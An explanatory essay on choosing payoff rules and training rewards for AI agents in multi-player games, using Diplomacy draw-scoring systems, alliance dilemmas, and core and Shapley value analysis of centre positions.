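# Designing rewards and payoffs for AI agents that negotiate, form coalitions and agree to draws

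## What is being designed: payoffs in a game of many players

A payoff rule assigns each player a number for every way a game can end. In chess, a win is usually worth one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. With three or more players, the designer must also decide things such as what second place is worth and how many points, if any, five survivors should each get if they agree to a draw. These choices affect how people play, because players who can bargain and form alliances will look for deals that score well. They also affect how AI agents play, since many learn by maximising a number that somebody chose.

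The main test case is Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer published in 1959. Its players have argued about scoring for about fifty years, and AI researchers began studying it because players must cooperate to do well.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Seven players each control one of the Great Powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 provinces that are supply centres. Russia starts with four of them and every other power with three, which leaves 12 unowned. A player can maintain one army or fleet for each centre they control, so capturing a centre from another player usually gives the captor one more unit and the other player one fewer. Chance determines only which player gets which country.

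Each turn the players talk, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. All units have the same strength and only one can stand in a province, so a lone unit cannot push another out. It needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. The second unit may belong to a different player. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues give a small example in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. France orders an army from Paris to Burgundy, Germany orders one there from Munich, and neither gets in. If a French unit in Marseilles supports the move, France takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles in the same turn, the attack cancels the support and the two armies block each other again, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out.

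Nothing the players tell each other is binding, even in writing, so a player can promise support and then order an attack. The version with messages is called "press", and "no-press" Diplomacy forbids them, although an unrequested support order can still signal friendship. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compared the two versions in a large collection of human games. Players gave about 14% of their support orders to somebody else's unit, with or without private messages. That support was decisive, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it, 7.7% of the time in no-press games and 23.6% in games with private messages. The gap is wide, but different people chose to play the two versions, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

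A player who holds 18 centres after an autumn turn wins outright, which players call a solo. Otherwise the survivors can agree to a draw. In Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), everyone who still has pieces on the board shares equally in the draw. The current edition, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), keeps the equal draw and adds two more endings, a turn limit and a time limit, at which the player with the most centres wins and tied players share the victory. A player with two centres therefore gets the same result from an agreed draw as a player with twelve, but loses to that player if the game reaches a limit first. Neither edition assigns numerical values to these results, so a group that wants to keep score has to choose its own. It particularly needs a value for draws, since about 60% of the human games that Paquette and colleagues tabulated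 ended in one.

### Three numbers for one game

Besides the payoff rule, anyone who builds an AI agent for such a game works with a training reward, which the learning algorithm is designed to increase, and an evaluation score, which researchers use to rank the finished agents.

The training reward comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought in more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, write the agent's goal in the standard way, as maximising the expected value of

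r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor (0.99 in their experiments) that makes later rewards count slightly less. The payoff rule appears nowhere in this expression. It influences the learning only so far as the designer has built it into the rewards.

An agent learning a game also needs opponents, and in self-play it plays against copies of itself. Brown and Sandholm (2019) used self-play to train Pluribus, a program that beat elite professionals at six-player poker. Pluribus started by playing randomly, with no human examples, and improved by working out which actions did better against earlier versions of its strategy.

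The game's payoff, the training reward and the evaluation score can differ considerably, as they did for DipNet, the Diplomacy agent that Paquette and colleagues built. They describe two common payoff rules, one that splits a draw equally among the survivors and one that splits it in proportion to supply centres. Their training reward was the average of two parts. The first gave +1 for each centre gained and −1 for each centre lost during the game. At the end, the second gave 34 points to a solo winner or divided them among the members of a draw in proportion to their centres. For evaluation they used TrueSkill, a rating system that infers skill from finishing orders. They ranked eliminated players by order of elimination and survivors by centre count.

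The table compares three invented endings for an agent playing England, which starts with three centres. In the payoff column, the members of a draw split one point equally. The training column leaves out discounting.

| How the game ends | England's payoff | England's training reward | England's finishing place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-way draw: England has 5 centres, the others 16 and 13 | 1/3 | (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 | 3rd |
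| Four-way draw: England has 8 centres, the others 12, 10 and 4 | 1/4 | (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5 | 3rd |
| France wins with 18: England has 9 centres, Turkey 7 | 0 | (6 + 0) / 2 = 3 | 2nd |

England does best with the three-way draw under the payoff rule, the four-way draw under the training reward, and the outright loss to France under the evaluation score. An agent trained on this reward therefore has reason to leave a fourth power alive if that earns it three more centres, even though the payoff rule penalises the larger draw. The agent would also score lower in evaluation than a rival that helped France win and came second.

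Two reasonable evaluation scores can give different impressions of the same pair of agents. Paquette and colleagues trained one version of DipNet to imitate human games and trained another further by self-play. The two versions had TrueSkill ratings of 28.1 and 27.4 respectively, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. But a single self-play agent playing against six imitators won 14.0% of its games alone, while a single imitator playing against six self-play agents won 6.2%. Anthony and colleagues, who trained Diplomacy agents at DeepMind, gave an agent 1 for a win, 1/n if it was one of n survivors when the game was still going after about 80 game-years, and 0 otherwise. That is close to the equal-shares payoff rule and would rank England's three endings in the same order.

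### Why two players can both gain when the total is fixed

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero however it ends. If they always add up to some other fixed total, the strategy is the same, and people loosely call the game zero-sum too. In a general-sum game the total varies, so some outcomes leave the players better off as a group than others.

With the same map and pieces, Diplomacy can be constant-sum or general-sum, depending on the payoff rule. If a solo win gives the winner 1 and a draw splits 1 among the survivors, the total is always 1, so the game is constant-sum. If a draw instead gives every player 0, the total is 1 after a solo win and 0 after a draw, which makes the game general-sum.

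Even when the total payoff for seven players is fixed, the combined payoff of any two of them can change. Suppose four survivors are about to draw for 1/4 each, but two of them cooperate to eliminate the weakest, and the remaining three then draw for 1/3 each. Both partners gain 1/12, and so does the third survivor, who didn't help. Their gains come from the eliminated player's 1/4, so the payoffs still add up to 1.

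Hughes and colleagues, also at DeepMind, reduced this situation to a toy game they call Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. Whoever holds the most chips at the end gets a payoff of 1, which tied players split equally. If everyone discards, everyone finishes with nothing and gets 1/3. If two players give their chips to each other, they get 1/2 each and the third player gets 0. But each partner would do even better by accepting a chip and then giving none back. Three agents that learned independently soon settled on discarding everything. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that always returned a gift, its partner learned to give.

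The paper calls this an alliance dilemma, meaning that two players would both gain by cooperating, given how the third behaves, but each has a reason to cheat or to fear being cheated. In its sample of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games with two actions each, 54% contained such a dilemma. The sample covers only one simple family of games, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere, but it shows that Gifting is not a rare exception.

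A coalition is a group of players who coordinate for their joint benefit. Game theorists often study coalitions by setting aside individual moves and asking what payoffs each possible group could secure for its members. The seven players in Diplomacy can form 120 groups of two or more, including 21 pairs. No rule holds a coalition together, so it lasts only while its members find it worth keeping.

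### What two-player theory guarantees

The standard tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a list of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Strategic games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a setting in which each player has preferences over combinations of everyone's actions. Those preferences determine whether any player would want to deviate, so a designer who changes the payoff rule may also change the equilibria.

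For two players in a zero-sum game, equilibrium theory is unusually helpful. Let A be the table of payoffs to one player, and let x and y be the two players' strategies, which may mix actions at random. The minimax theorem states that

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = V.

The left side is the most the first player can be sure of getting, and the right side is the least the second player can hold them to. The two are equal, so the game has a definite value V. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the first player an average of at least V, and the second player at least −V, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors that strategy is to choose each action with probability 1/3, and nobody can beat it on average. If a game has several equilibria, each player can pick a strategy from any of them without consulting the other, and the two strategies still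 form an equilibrium. This is why researchers could compute a strategy for two-player poker in advance and use it without knowing who the opponent would be.

Neither guarantee holds with three or more players, even in a zero-sum game. The first fails in Gifting, where always discarding is an equilibrium strategy that yields 1/3 if the others also discard but nothing if they trade with each other. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show that the second fails. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Players who each correctly compute one on their own will probably end up unevenly spaced.

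Pluribus won at six-player poker with neither guarantee, so an agent can play well without them. Anthony and colleagues doubt that we can infer much about Diplomacy from this success, because poker forbids collusion and players often fold until only two are left in the hand. In Diplomacy, alliances are crucial and two-player situations are rare. Their doubt seems right, and it means that the designer of a payoff rule has less theory to rely on than the designer of a chess program.

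### The decisions in order

The designer first decides how to divide the points after each kind of ending, which also settles whether the total is fixed. That division determines which alliances are worthwhile, so the designer next has to predict who will join with whom. The designer also has to decide separately how many points players get for a draw and what to do about players who agree on one before the game starts. If the agents are supposed to find joint gains, the designer has to let the total vary and decide whether the agents' promises are binding.

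The designer chooses the training reward after settling the payoffs, because until then there is no way to tell whether a convenient substitute, such as a point per captured centre, leads the agent to pursue something else. Equilibrium analysis can then expose some faults on paper. Agents built on language models may learn the payoffs from a written description, so the designer also has to choose its wording. The last step is to run trial games and see how the agents play, using an evaluation score chosen before the results come in.

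## Choosing how the points are divided

During a long argument among Diplomacy players over what second place should be worth, *Objectives Other Than Winning* (Calhamer, 1974) described the end of a postal game. Three players were left with 17, 11 and 6 centres, and the leader needed only one more to win. The second player could have secured second place by giving the leader a centre, ending the game at 18-10-6, but cared only about winning or drawing. The third player would have settled for second place but couldn't reach it, because attacking the second player would have let the leader win at once. So the two joined forces and held on for a three-way draw.

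A payoff rule settles that question for everyone before the game starts. Players have invented many such rules, and the World Diplomacy Database sorts its list of tournament rules by whether they count draws, centres, finishing ranks or some mixture.

### The same position under six rules

To compare the rules, we count a solo as 1 point for the winner and 0 for everyone else. The rules then differ in how many points each player gets for a draw. Here k is the number of players who survive to agree to the draw, and c is the number of centres that one of them holds. The last three columns of the table give the payoffs if Calhamer's three players draw with 17, 11 and 6 centres.

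| Rule | Payoff in the draw | 17 centres | 11 centres | 6 centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-takes-all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat draw value | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Draw-size | 1/k | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Proportional | c/34 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Sum-of-squares | c² divided by the sum of all players' squares | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| C-Diplo | (1 + c + bonus for finishing place)/100 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

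*Tournament Scoring*, a series on a Diplomacy blog, credits Calhamer with the basic draw-size rule. The proportional rule, as *Tournament Scoring Part 4* (2020) explains it, turns centre counts into percentages. Under sum-of-squares, if three players hold 17, 11 and 6 centres, the leader gets 17² / (17² + 11² + 6²) = 289/446, or about 0.65. Squaring makes a player's share depend on how the other centres are spread. A player with 17 centres gets 0.50 if a single opponent holds the other 17, but 0.86 if six opponents split them as evenly as possible.

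C-Diplo is a tournament rule based partly on rank. Each player gets 1 point for taking part and 1 per centre, with a bonus of 38 for finishing first, 14 for second and 7 for third. The points total 100 across all players. Carnage, another tournament rule, is based almost entirely on rank, with a tiny bonus for centres.

The flat value comes from *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (2019), a discussion on webDiplomacy in which a player who posts as captainmeme suggested 100 points for a solo and 10 for each player in a draw of any size. The total then varies with the result, since a three-way draw awards 30 points and a solo 100. This is a problem for a website with a permanent ranking, because people who play more games would collect more points whatever their skill. Captainmeme therefore accepted that webDiplomacy needed a fixed total, even though the flat value seemed closer to the intended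 game. Someone designing payoffs for AI agents may not have such a ranking, in which case they can let the total vary.

When the total number of points varies, rescaling it to 100% changes the players' incentives. An online world championship used a rule that captainmeme described in *A New PPSC?* (2022): 30 points for surviving, 10 per centre and 48 for the leader. If four players have 12, 11, 10 and 1 centres, and the ten-centre player eliminates the smallest, the eleven-centre player still has 140 points. But the total drops from 508 to 478, so that player's share rises from 27.6% to 29.3%. Rescaling therefore gives the eleven-centre player a reason to want somebody else eliminated, which the original rule did not do.

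### Paying players who lose

Calhamer called the two sides of the old argument the "Win Only" and "Strong Second" schools. "Win Only" players thought anyone who couldn't win should try to draw. "Strong Second" players wanted credit for other results too, particularly finishing second with ten or more centres.

The second group's view is easy to sympathise with, because Diplomacy is long and exhausting, and a player who ends with ten centres has surely done better than one who went out early. Calhamer granted this, but pointed out that the second-placed player would normally lead the resistance to the winner and so bears some of the blame when it fails. He also didn't accept that valuing a strong second was more realistic. If the winner has conquered Europe, the runner-up is only the last to fall, and he noted that the Mongols gave their worst treatment to the enemies who held out longest.

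His best argument concerns bargaining. A draw stops the leader from winning, but another player's second place doesn't hurt the leader, so the leader can help anyone who wants it. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* adds that the leader can promise second place to the most dangerous opponent and has no reason to break the promise. This matters because Diplomacy has no binding agreements and most promises are worth breaking at some point.

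The 17-11-6 position shows how much the payoff rule affects this deal. The next table gives the second player's payoff for holding out for the draw and for handing over one centre. It includes three rules that give points to players who survive a defeat.

| Rule | Draw at 17-11-6 | Defeat at 18-10-6 | Cost of handing over the centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-takes-all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw-size | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
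| Proportional, nothing for a defeat | 0.324 | 0 | 0.324 |
| Sum-of-squares | 0.271 | 0 | 0.271 |
| Proportional after draws and defeats | 0.324 | 0.294 | 0.029 |
| webDiplomacy's old points per supply centre | 0.333 | 0.294 | 0.039 |
| Burgess's proposal | 0.283 | 0.300 | −0.017 |

If losers score in proportion to their centres, surrendering loses a player about nine-tenths less, and the leader can easily make up the rest. Suppose the second player gives up one centre and the leader helps them take two from the third player. The game then ends 18-12-4, and the second player gets 12/34, or 0.353. This is more than they would get from either kind of draw, but it leaves the third player worse off.

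webDiplomacy used a rule of this kind, called points per supply centre or PPSC. It split draws equally but divided the points by centres after a solo. In *Moderate scoring systems* (2022), captainmeme explained that anyone with more than the average number of centres therefore preferred a solo to a draw, no matter who won it. With three survivors the average is 11.3, so Calhamer's second player falls just short. With five survivors it is 6.8, and a player with only seven centres would rather see somebody win.

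captainmeme believed the site had offered PPSC as a gentler option for beginners, who would keep some points if they let another player reach 18. There are two accounts of why it went. The site's own explanation blames strong seconds: players were helping others to win in return for more centres. The developer who added sum-of-squares to webDiplomacy wrote in *A New PPSC?* that very few people were choosing PPSC, and that the site's data showed fewer games starting as the number of settings grew. The two reasons are compatible, since players may have avoided PPSC because of the strong seconds, but neither account gives figures. The rule still has a defender in the player JECE, who insists that draws should be equal and objects to sum-of-squares for that reason.

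Burgess went further in *Proposed DipCon Scoring System*, with a rule meant to stop large powers settling for draws. In a draw, each of the k survivors starts with 100/k points and loses the difference between their centre count and that of the smallest survivor. At 17-11-6 the players get 22.3, 28.3 and 33.3 points, so the largest power gets the least. After a solo, the winner gets 100 points and each survivor gets three per centre. Burgess saw that a player who lost with 16 centres would get 48 points, almost as much as the 50 for an even two-way draw, and he liked that because it made trying to win less risky. But it also makes losing on purpose attractive. Calhamer's second player gains 1.7 points by giving the leader the winning centre, and the leader gains 77.7.

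Under winner-takes-all scoring, the second player has no reason to surrender, but the only reason to resist is the hope of winning later. When a draw is worth nothing, players who have lost that hope may as well stop trying. Calhamer also warned that players have less reason to unite against the leader if a draw is worth too little, and may play for a draw from the start if it is worth too much. The 17-11-6 alliance holds together under rules that give some points for a draw and none for a defeat.

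They only do so if everyone believes in them. In *Kibitz for Diplomatic Go*, a discussion of a multi-player version of Go, the game's organiser observed that a leader would like the others to be happy with second place, and that uncertainty about what the others want is part of such games. Brandon Fogel, a tournament player writing about scoring in the magazine *Diplomacy World* (2020), compares players with different values to Scrabble players who disagree about how to win. They may all make legal moves, but they aren't really competing. Designers should therefore give every agent the same payoff rule and make sure they all know it, unless the experiment is about mismatched aims.

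### Equal shares and the smallest survivor

In *Scoring Draws*, Norman decided that a player with one centre should not get as much from a draw as a player with 17. He came to this view after conquering the northern half of the board as England in a tournament game, and he thought the rulebook should drop the word "equally".

Calhamer had three reasons for keeping equal shares. First, any survivor might still win if the game continued, unlike an eliminated player. Second, a small power that expects an equal share will fight for it, and if it gave up, its collapse might let the leader win. Third, draws need everyone's agreement, so a large power that resents sharing with a small one can refuse to agree for a few moves and try to eliminate it first. If it can't, the small power must have something in its favour, such as a strong position, a protector, or attackers who can't agree on who gets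 the territory.

This last argument depends on the players having enough time. At a tournament with a fixed finishing hour, a small power may survive only because the game stopped. The argument also gives large powers a reason to eliminate small ones before they agree to anything. Calhamer admitted that three or four players might forget about winning and concentrate on knocking out the rest.

The 12-11-10-1 position shows how strong that temptation is. Under draw-size scoring, eliminating the smallest power raises every remaining share from 1/4 to 1/3, whoever takes the centre. The leader gains nothing by taking a centre from the eleven-centre rival, unless doing so brings a solo closer. So the three large powers share an interest in eliminating the smallest power rather than in stopping each other.

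Sum-of-squares reverses the leader's priorities. The leader's share starts at 144/366, or 0.393. Eliminating the smallest power makes the position 13-11-10 and raises it to 0.433, a gain of 0.040. Taking a centre from the eleven-centre rival instead makes the position 13-10-10-1 and raises it to 0.457, a gain of 0.063. The ten-centre player now has a reason to protect the smallest power from the leader, because its elimination would cut the ten-centre player's own share from 0.273 to 0.256.

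Under proportional scoring, a captured centre is worth 1/34, or about 0.029, wherever it comes from, and a player's share doesn't change when centres move between other players.

The smallest player's score depends heavily on which rule is used. A draw at 12-11-10-1 gives that player 0.25 under draw-size scoring, 0.029 under proportional scoring and 0.003 under sum-of-squares. The sum-of-squares score is low enough to be a concern for anyone who wants weak agents to keep trying.

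### Draw-size against sum-of-squares

In 2019 the webDiplomacy player swordsman3003 wrote an essay in favour of draw-size scoring, and captainmeme wrote one against it. Another player, Peregrine Falcon, called draw-size the default because the rulebook has survivors share equally in a draw. captainmeme replied that "equally" could just as well mean that everyone gets the same result, a draw, worth the same however many players are in it. Dividing a single point among them was a later addition.

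The history doesn't settle the matter. Luiz Neto, writing in *Diplomacy World* (2020), found that Calhamer's draft of about 1958 had the survivors share "the victory" equally, while the 1959 rules said only that they draw. Because the rules have never assigned points to a draw, captainmeme's reading seems at least as natural. It would also remove any reward for reducing the number of players in a draw.

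The practical complaint against draw-size scoring is that it interferes with attempts to win. In *Moderate scoring systems*, the player Theodoric gave the example of a solo attempt that prevents players across the board from finishing off a weak power. If the attempt stalls at 17 centres in a four-way draw, the player who made it earns 1/4, but would have earned 1/3 by playing cautiously and letting the elimination go ahead. One player answered this sort of complaint by saying that nobody has to spend ten game-years hunting a small power, since they can include it in the draw. Players can do that, but only by ignoring the score, which an agent trained to maximise the score won't do.

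A player called nopunin10did (2019) tried to settle the point in *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, using data from 179 games on PlayDip, a site that uses draw-size scoring for its rated games. Solos were strongly associated with a high sum-of-squares score for the leader, but not with the number of players eliminated or the size of the draw. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a solo winner has at least 18 centres and the formula rewards large centre counts, so winners will almost always score highly. nopunin10did acknowledged this and suggested checking positions from the middle of games instead. The lack of an association between eliminations and solos is more interesting, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest one.

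Peregrine Falcon's main objection to sum-of-squares was that a player with 17 centres can get about 85% of the points without winning. captainmeme defended the squaring by arguing that players trying for a solo keep their opponents divided, so the rule rewards good preparation for a solo, but agreed that the largest shares could be too high. Peregrine Falcon answered that a divided board is only a means to a solo and needs no reward of its own. The critics have the better argument here, because at 17-11-6 the leader already has 65% of a winner's payoff and so gains less from the last centre than under any other rule in the first table.

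The other main objection was that small survivors get too little. A player with one centre may be essential to stopping a solo and still get as little as 1/546 of the points, as in a 17-16-1 split. captainmeme had no good answer, because moving points from large survivors to small ones within a fixed total makes it worthwhile to eliminate the small ones. Two years later, in *How often do games draw?*, swordsman3003 argued even more strongly that this was the great flaw of every rule that counts centres, since players are often crippled early and then have little to play for.

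The *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System* of ManorCon, a British convention, replaces c² with c² + 4c + 16 and sums over all seven players, including those already eliminated. The one-centre player at 12-11-10-1 gets 3.4% of the points instead of 0.3%. The most a player can score with 17 centres falls from 86 points to 64. But a solo scores only 75, so the leader can still get 85% of a winner's score without winning.

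A proportional split is the obvious compromise. It gives the one-centre player about a fifth of the average score and never gives anyone more than half the points for a draw. In *Scoring systems*, teccles (2020) liked it because players could concentrate on their own centres and ignore how the others were distributed. Another player replied that this was also its weakness. If the third player at 17-11-6 takes a centre from the leader, the second player's share rises from 0.271 to 0.284 under sum-of-squares but stays the same under proportional scoring, so proportional scoring gives the second player less reason to help hold the leader back. It may also discourage players from giving up a centre to secure a draw. One webDiplomacy player who often gave up centres for this reason expected people to haggle over them if the scoring changed.

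Its simplicity is another advantage. captainmeme ran a league that used sum-of-squares and noticed that newcomers rarely worked out their scores. Most tried to get as many centres as they could, or to survive if things went badly, so they were in effect playing under a different rule from the official one. A program that computes the formula exactly avoids this problem.

### Tribute

Fogel listed five things that a rule might reward: leading the board, surviving, gaining centres, growing further once ahead, and taking centres from the leader rather than from other players. He measured each by how much a single centre changes a player's score, averaged over every possible distribution of centres in which nobody has won. Draw-size scoring rewarded survival well but gave no reward for leading. C-Diplo gave a large reward for taking the lead and very little for growing after that. Sum-of-squares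 was the only common rule that gave leaders much reason to keep growing, but it also gave second place enough points to make being the leader's junior partner attractive. Under most of the rules, small powers gained more by fighting each other than by fighting the leader.

These measurements assume that every distribution is equally likely, which is certainly not true in real games, and they extend only one centre ahead. They are useful for finding faults in a rule but predict whole games poorly.

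Fogel and three fellow members of a Chicago club designed a rule called Tribute to do well on all five. A solo scores 100 points. In a draw, players get 1 point per centre and the survivors split another 66 points equally. Each of the other survivors then gives the leader 1 point for every centre the leader has above six, up to their whole share of the 66. At 17-11-6, each player starts with 22 points plus their centres, and the two smaller powers give the leader 11 each, so the scores are 61, 22 and 17. Compared with sum-of-squares, the smallest power gets about twice as much and the second player gets less. Each of the others also loses a point for every centre the leader gains above six, until their share of the 66 runs out, so even a player who can't reach the leader has a reason to care about the leader's gains.

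One webDiplomacy player doubted that this would turn people against the leader. Taking a centre from the leader earns 2 points and taking one from anybody else earns 1, but cutting a four-way draw to three adds 5.5 points to each survivor's share. Fogel replied in a follow-up article in *Diplomacy World* that eliminations earn little compared with the 20 to 40 points for leading the board. That answers the objection only for players who can still hope to lead. The others often gain more by eliminating a weak neighbour than by attacking the leader, and Fogel agreed that they always score more in a smaller draw.

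In the first six months of play, ties for the lead were unexpectedly common. At a Chicago tournament, five of the seven first-round games ended this way, including one four-way tie. In an online league, one of the first seven Tribute games ended in a tie for the lead, as did three of the six played after the Chicago tournament. The designers had made second place unattractive, which led allies to arrange a joint first place. The tournament format also encouraged ties, because players needed only a moderate score to reach the final.

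Such a deal is fragile. At 12-12-10 the two leaders get 37 points each, but if one takes a centre from the other, making it 13-11-10, they get 49 and 26. Tribute replaced a safe partnership between a leader and a runner-up with a risky one between equals. Fogel wondered whether that tension might improve the game, and whether the reward for leading was too high. A designer of AI agents might welcome or dislike this change, depending on whether the aim is to study trust or to produce winners.

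| Rule | What it encourages | What it discourages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-takes-all | Trying to win, even at long odds | Helping to stop a winner once your own chances have gone |
| Flat draw value | Trying to win, and uniting against a leader when that fails | Spending turns on eliminating small powers |
| Draw-size | Fighting on with one centre; eliminating weak players before a draw | Solo attempts that leave small powers alive |
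| Proportional | Taking centres from anyone | Giving up a centre to secure a draw |
| Sum-of-squares | Weakening large rivals and keeping opponents divided | Fighting on with one or two centres; risking a large lead to win |
| C-Diplo | Taking first place, even from an ally | Growing further once ahead without a solo in reach |
| Payment by centres after a defeat | Helping the leader win in return for centres | Joining a last defence against the leader |
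| Tribute | Leading the board, alone or in an agreed tie; keeping the leader small | Settling for second place |

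## Predicting which coalitions will form

When the centres are split 17-11-6, the second player could help the leader reach 18 or join the third player to prevent it. The payoff rule affects that choice, so a designer needs to predict which partnerships a rule will produce. Cooperative game theory, which studies groups that can make enforceable agreements, has two standard tools for this, the core and the Shapley value. Both leave out much of Diplomacy, and trying them on small positions is the easiest way to see what is missing.

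### What a group can secure

*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definitions. A cooperative game has a set of players and a function v that assigns every coalition C a worth, v(C), the total payoff its members can get by working together. Payoffs are transferable if the members can split that total however they like, as they could with money.

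Suppose all the players share the worth of the whole group, and player i gets xᵢ. The division is in the core if no coalition could do better on its own, so for every coalition C the members' payoffs must add up to at least v(C). A game may have many such divisions or none.

The Shapley value always gives exactly one division. Imagine that the players arrive in a random order and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the worth of those already there. Player i's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all n! orders:

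φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)].

The Shapley value is the only way to divide the total worth among the players that meets three conditions. Players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share, players who never add anything get nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. If every coalition is worth 1 when it wins and 0 when it loses, a player's Shapley value is the fraction of possible joining orders in which their arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

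Bachrach and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 seats in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2, and 50 seats make a majority. Seats affect a party's Shapley value only by determining which coalitions have a majority. Any two parties can govern together, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with two seats.

### Treating centres as votes

The same method works for Diplomacy if we treat centres as votes and give a coalition a value of 1 when its members hold at least 18 centres and 0 otherwise. This toy model ignores the map, the units' positions and players' ability to break promises.

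At 12-11-11, any two players have enough centres and nobody has enough alone. A division in the core would have to satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Adding these inequalities gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so the three players would need at least 1.5 between them. They have only 1 to share, so the core is empty. If two of them agree to take half each, the third can offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4, and then the player left out can make a better offer. The Shapley value is 1/3 each, which is a reasonable summary of their bargaining power but doesn't predict which pair will form.

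Calhamer (1965), in *The Tactics of Diplomacy*, wrote that players keep changing sides to oppose whoever is strongest, so that few games would ever produce a winner. An empty core is consistent with these changes, but it doesn't explain why players target the strongest, because in the toy model the player with 12 centres is no stronger than the others.

At 17-11-6, the leader wins with either partner, while the other two together have 17 centres, one too few to win. The core now requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1. Since the total is 1, the leader gets everything. The leader needs only one more centre and either of the others can supply it, so those two compete by accepting smaller shares until they get nothing. The Shapley value is less extreme, giving the leader 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Of the six orders in which the players can join, the leader completes a winning coalition in the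 four where it doesn't join first, and the second player to join completes it in the other two.

In Calhamer's game, the two smaller players held the leader to a draw. The toy model can't represent this, because it assigns zero value to a coalition that stops another player from winning.

### Adding the power to block

We can fix the model by including the payoffs from draws. Let a be the leader's payoff in a three-way draw and b the combined payoff of the other two players. If the two smaller players can hold a defensive line together, their coalition is worth b, and the leader alone is worth a. The leader and either smaller player can still get a solo win, so their coalition is worth 1. The Shapley value is then (2 + a − b)/3 for the leader and (1 − a + b)/6 for each of the others, which gives the following results at 17-11-6.

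| Rule | Leader's draw payoff (a) | Others' combined draw payoff (b) | Leader's Shapley value | Each smaller player's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-takes-all | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Flat draw value | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Draw-size | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Proportional | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Sum-of-squares | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The leader's bargaining position is weakest under draw-size scoring and strongest under sum-of-squares scoring. The two smaller players have equal values even when the rule gives them very different scores for a draw, because they are equally able to give the leader the win.

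The core is empty under every rule in the table except winner-takes-all. The leader's possible partnerships still require the other two to get nothing, but the other two can now secure b by holding the line. Under draw-size scoring, the leader could offer the second player half of a solo, and both would prefer that to a third each. The third player, left with nothing, would then offer to accept less than half, and so on. By this reasoning the defensive alliance should have been under constant threat, yet it held, possibly because the leader had no way to share the score from a solo.

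### A solo has only one winner

When two allies hold 23 centres between them, only one can win, by reaching 18, and the other gets nothing unless the payoff rule rewards a defeat. The coalition does have the worth of 1 that the model assigns to it, but all of it goes to one member. Allies who want to share it need a draw, a lottery or a side payment.

The obvious way for two allies to share the payoff is to eliminate everyone else and agree to a draw, which gives them 1/2 each under draw-size scoring. But each will then be close to the 18 centres needed to win, and the first to betray the other may win outright. In *Whittling the Draw Size*, a player looking back on 42 years of Diplomacy remembered only one genuine two-way draw, a deadlock at 17-17. Most players who want a small draw therefore aim for a three-way draw, in which a third player also gets a share.

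In a lottery, the allies toss a coin for the solo, so each expects 1/2. Hughes and colleagues studied a small game, Odd One Out, that shows what the coin is worth. Three players each choose one of two actions. A player whose choice differs from the other two wins everything, and if all three choose alike they share equally. Suppose the third player always makes the same choice. If both allies copy it, they get 1/3 each. If exactly one copies it, the other wins. If neither does, the third player wins. When each ally copies independently with probability p, their combined expected payoff is

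2p²/3 + 2p(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 3/4 and gives them 3/8 each. If they toss one coin to decide which of them copies, one ally always wins and they average 1/2 each. The learning agents in the experiment had no shared coin and drifted towards never copying, which gave both of them nothing.

The loser of the toss in Odd One Out has no reason to back out, since refusing to copy would only let the third player win. In Diplomacy the loser could often break the deal and hold out for a draw, so the lottery needs enforcement. A side payment, such as money or points from outside the game, also needs enforcement, because the winner has little reason to pay once the game is over.

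Because a solo can't be shared, a player can also have a lot of power but nothing to gain from using it. A kingmaker is a player who cannot win but decides who does. At 16-16-2, the smallest player can end the game by giving both centres to either rival, or refuse and stay in the draw. In the voting model, this position is equivalent to the 49-49-2 parliament, so the smallest player's Shapley value is 1/3. Without side payments, a kingmaker gains nothing by choosing a winner and loses their share of the draw. That share is 0.333 under draw-size scoring, 0.059 under proportional scoring, 0.008 under sum-of-squares and zero under winner-takes-all.

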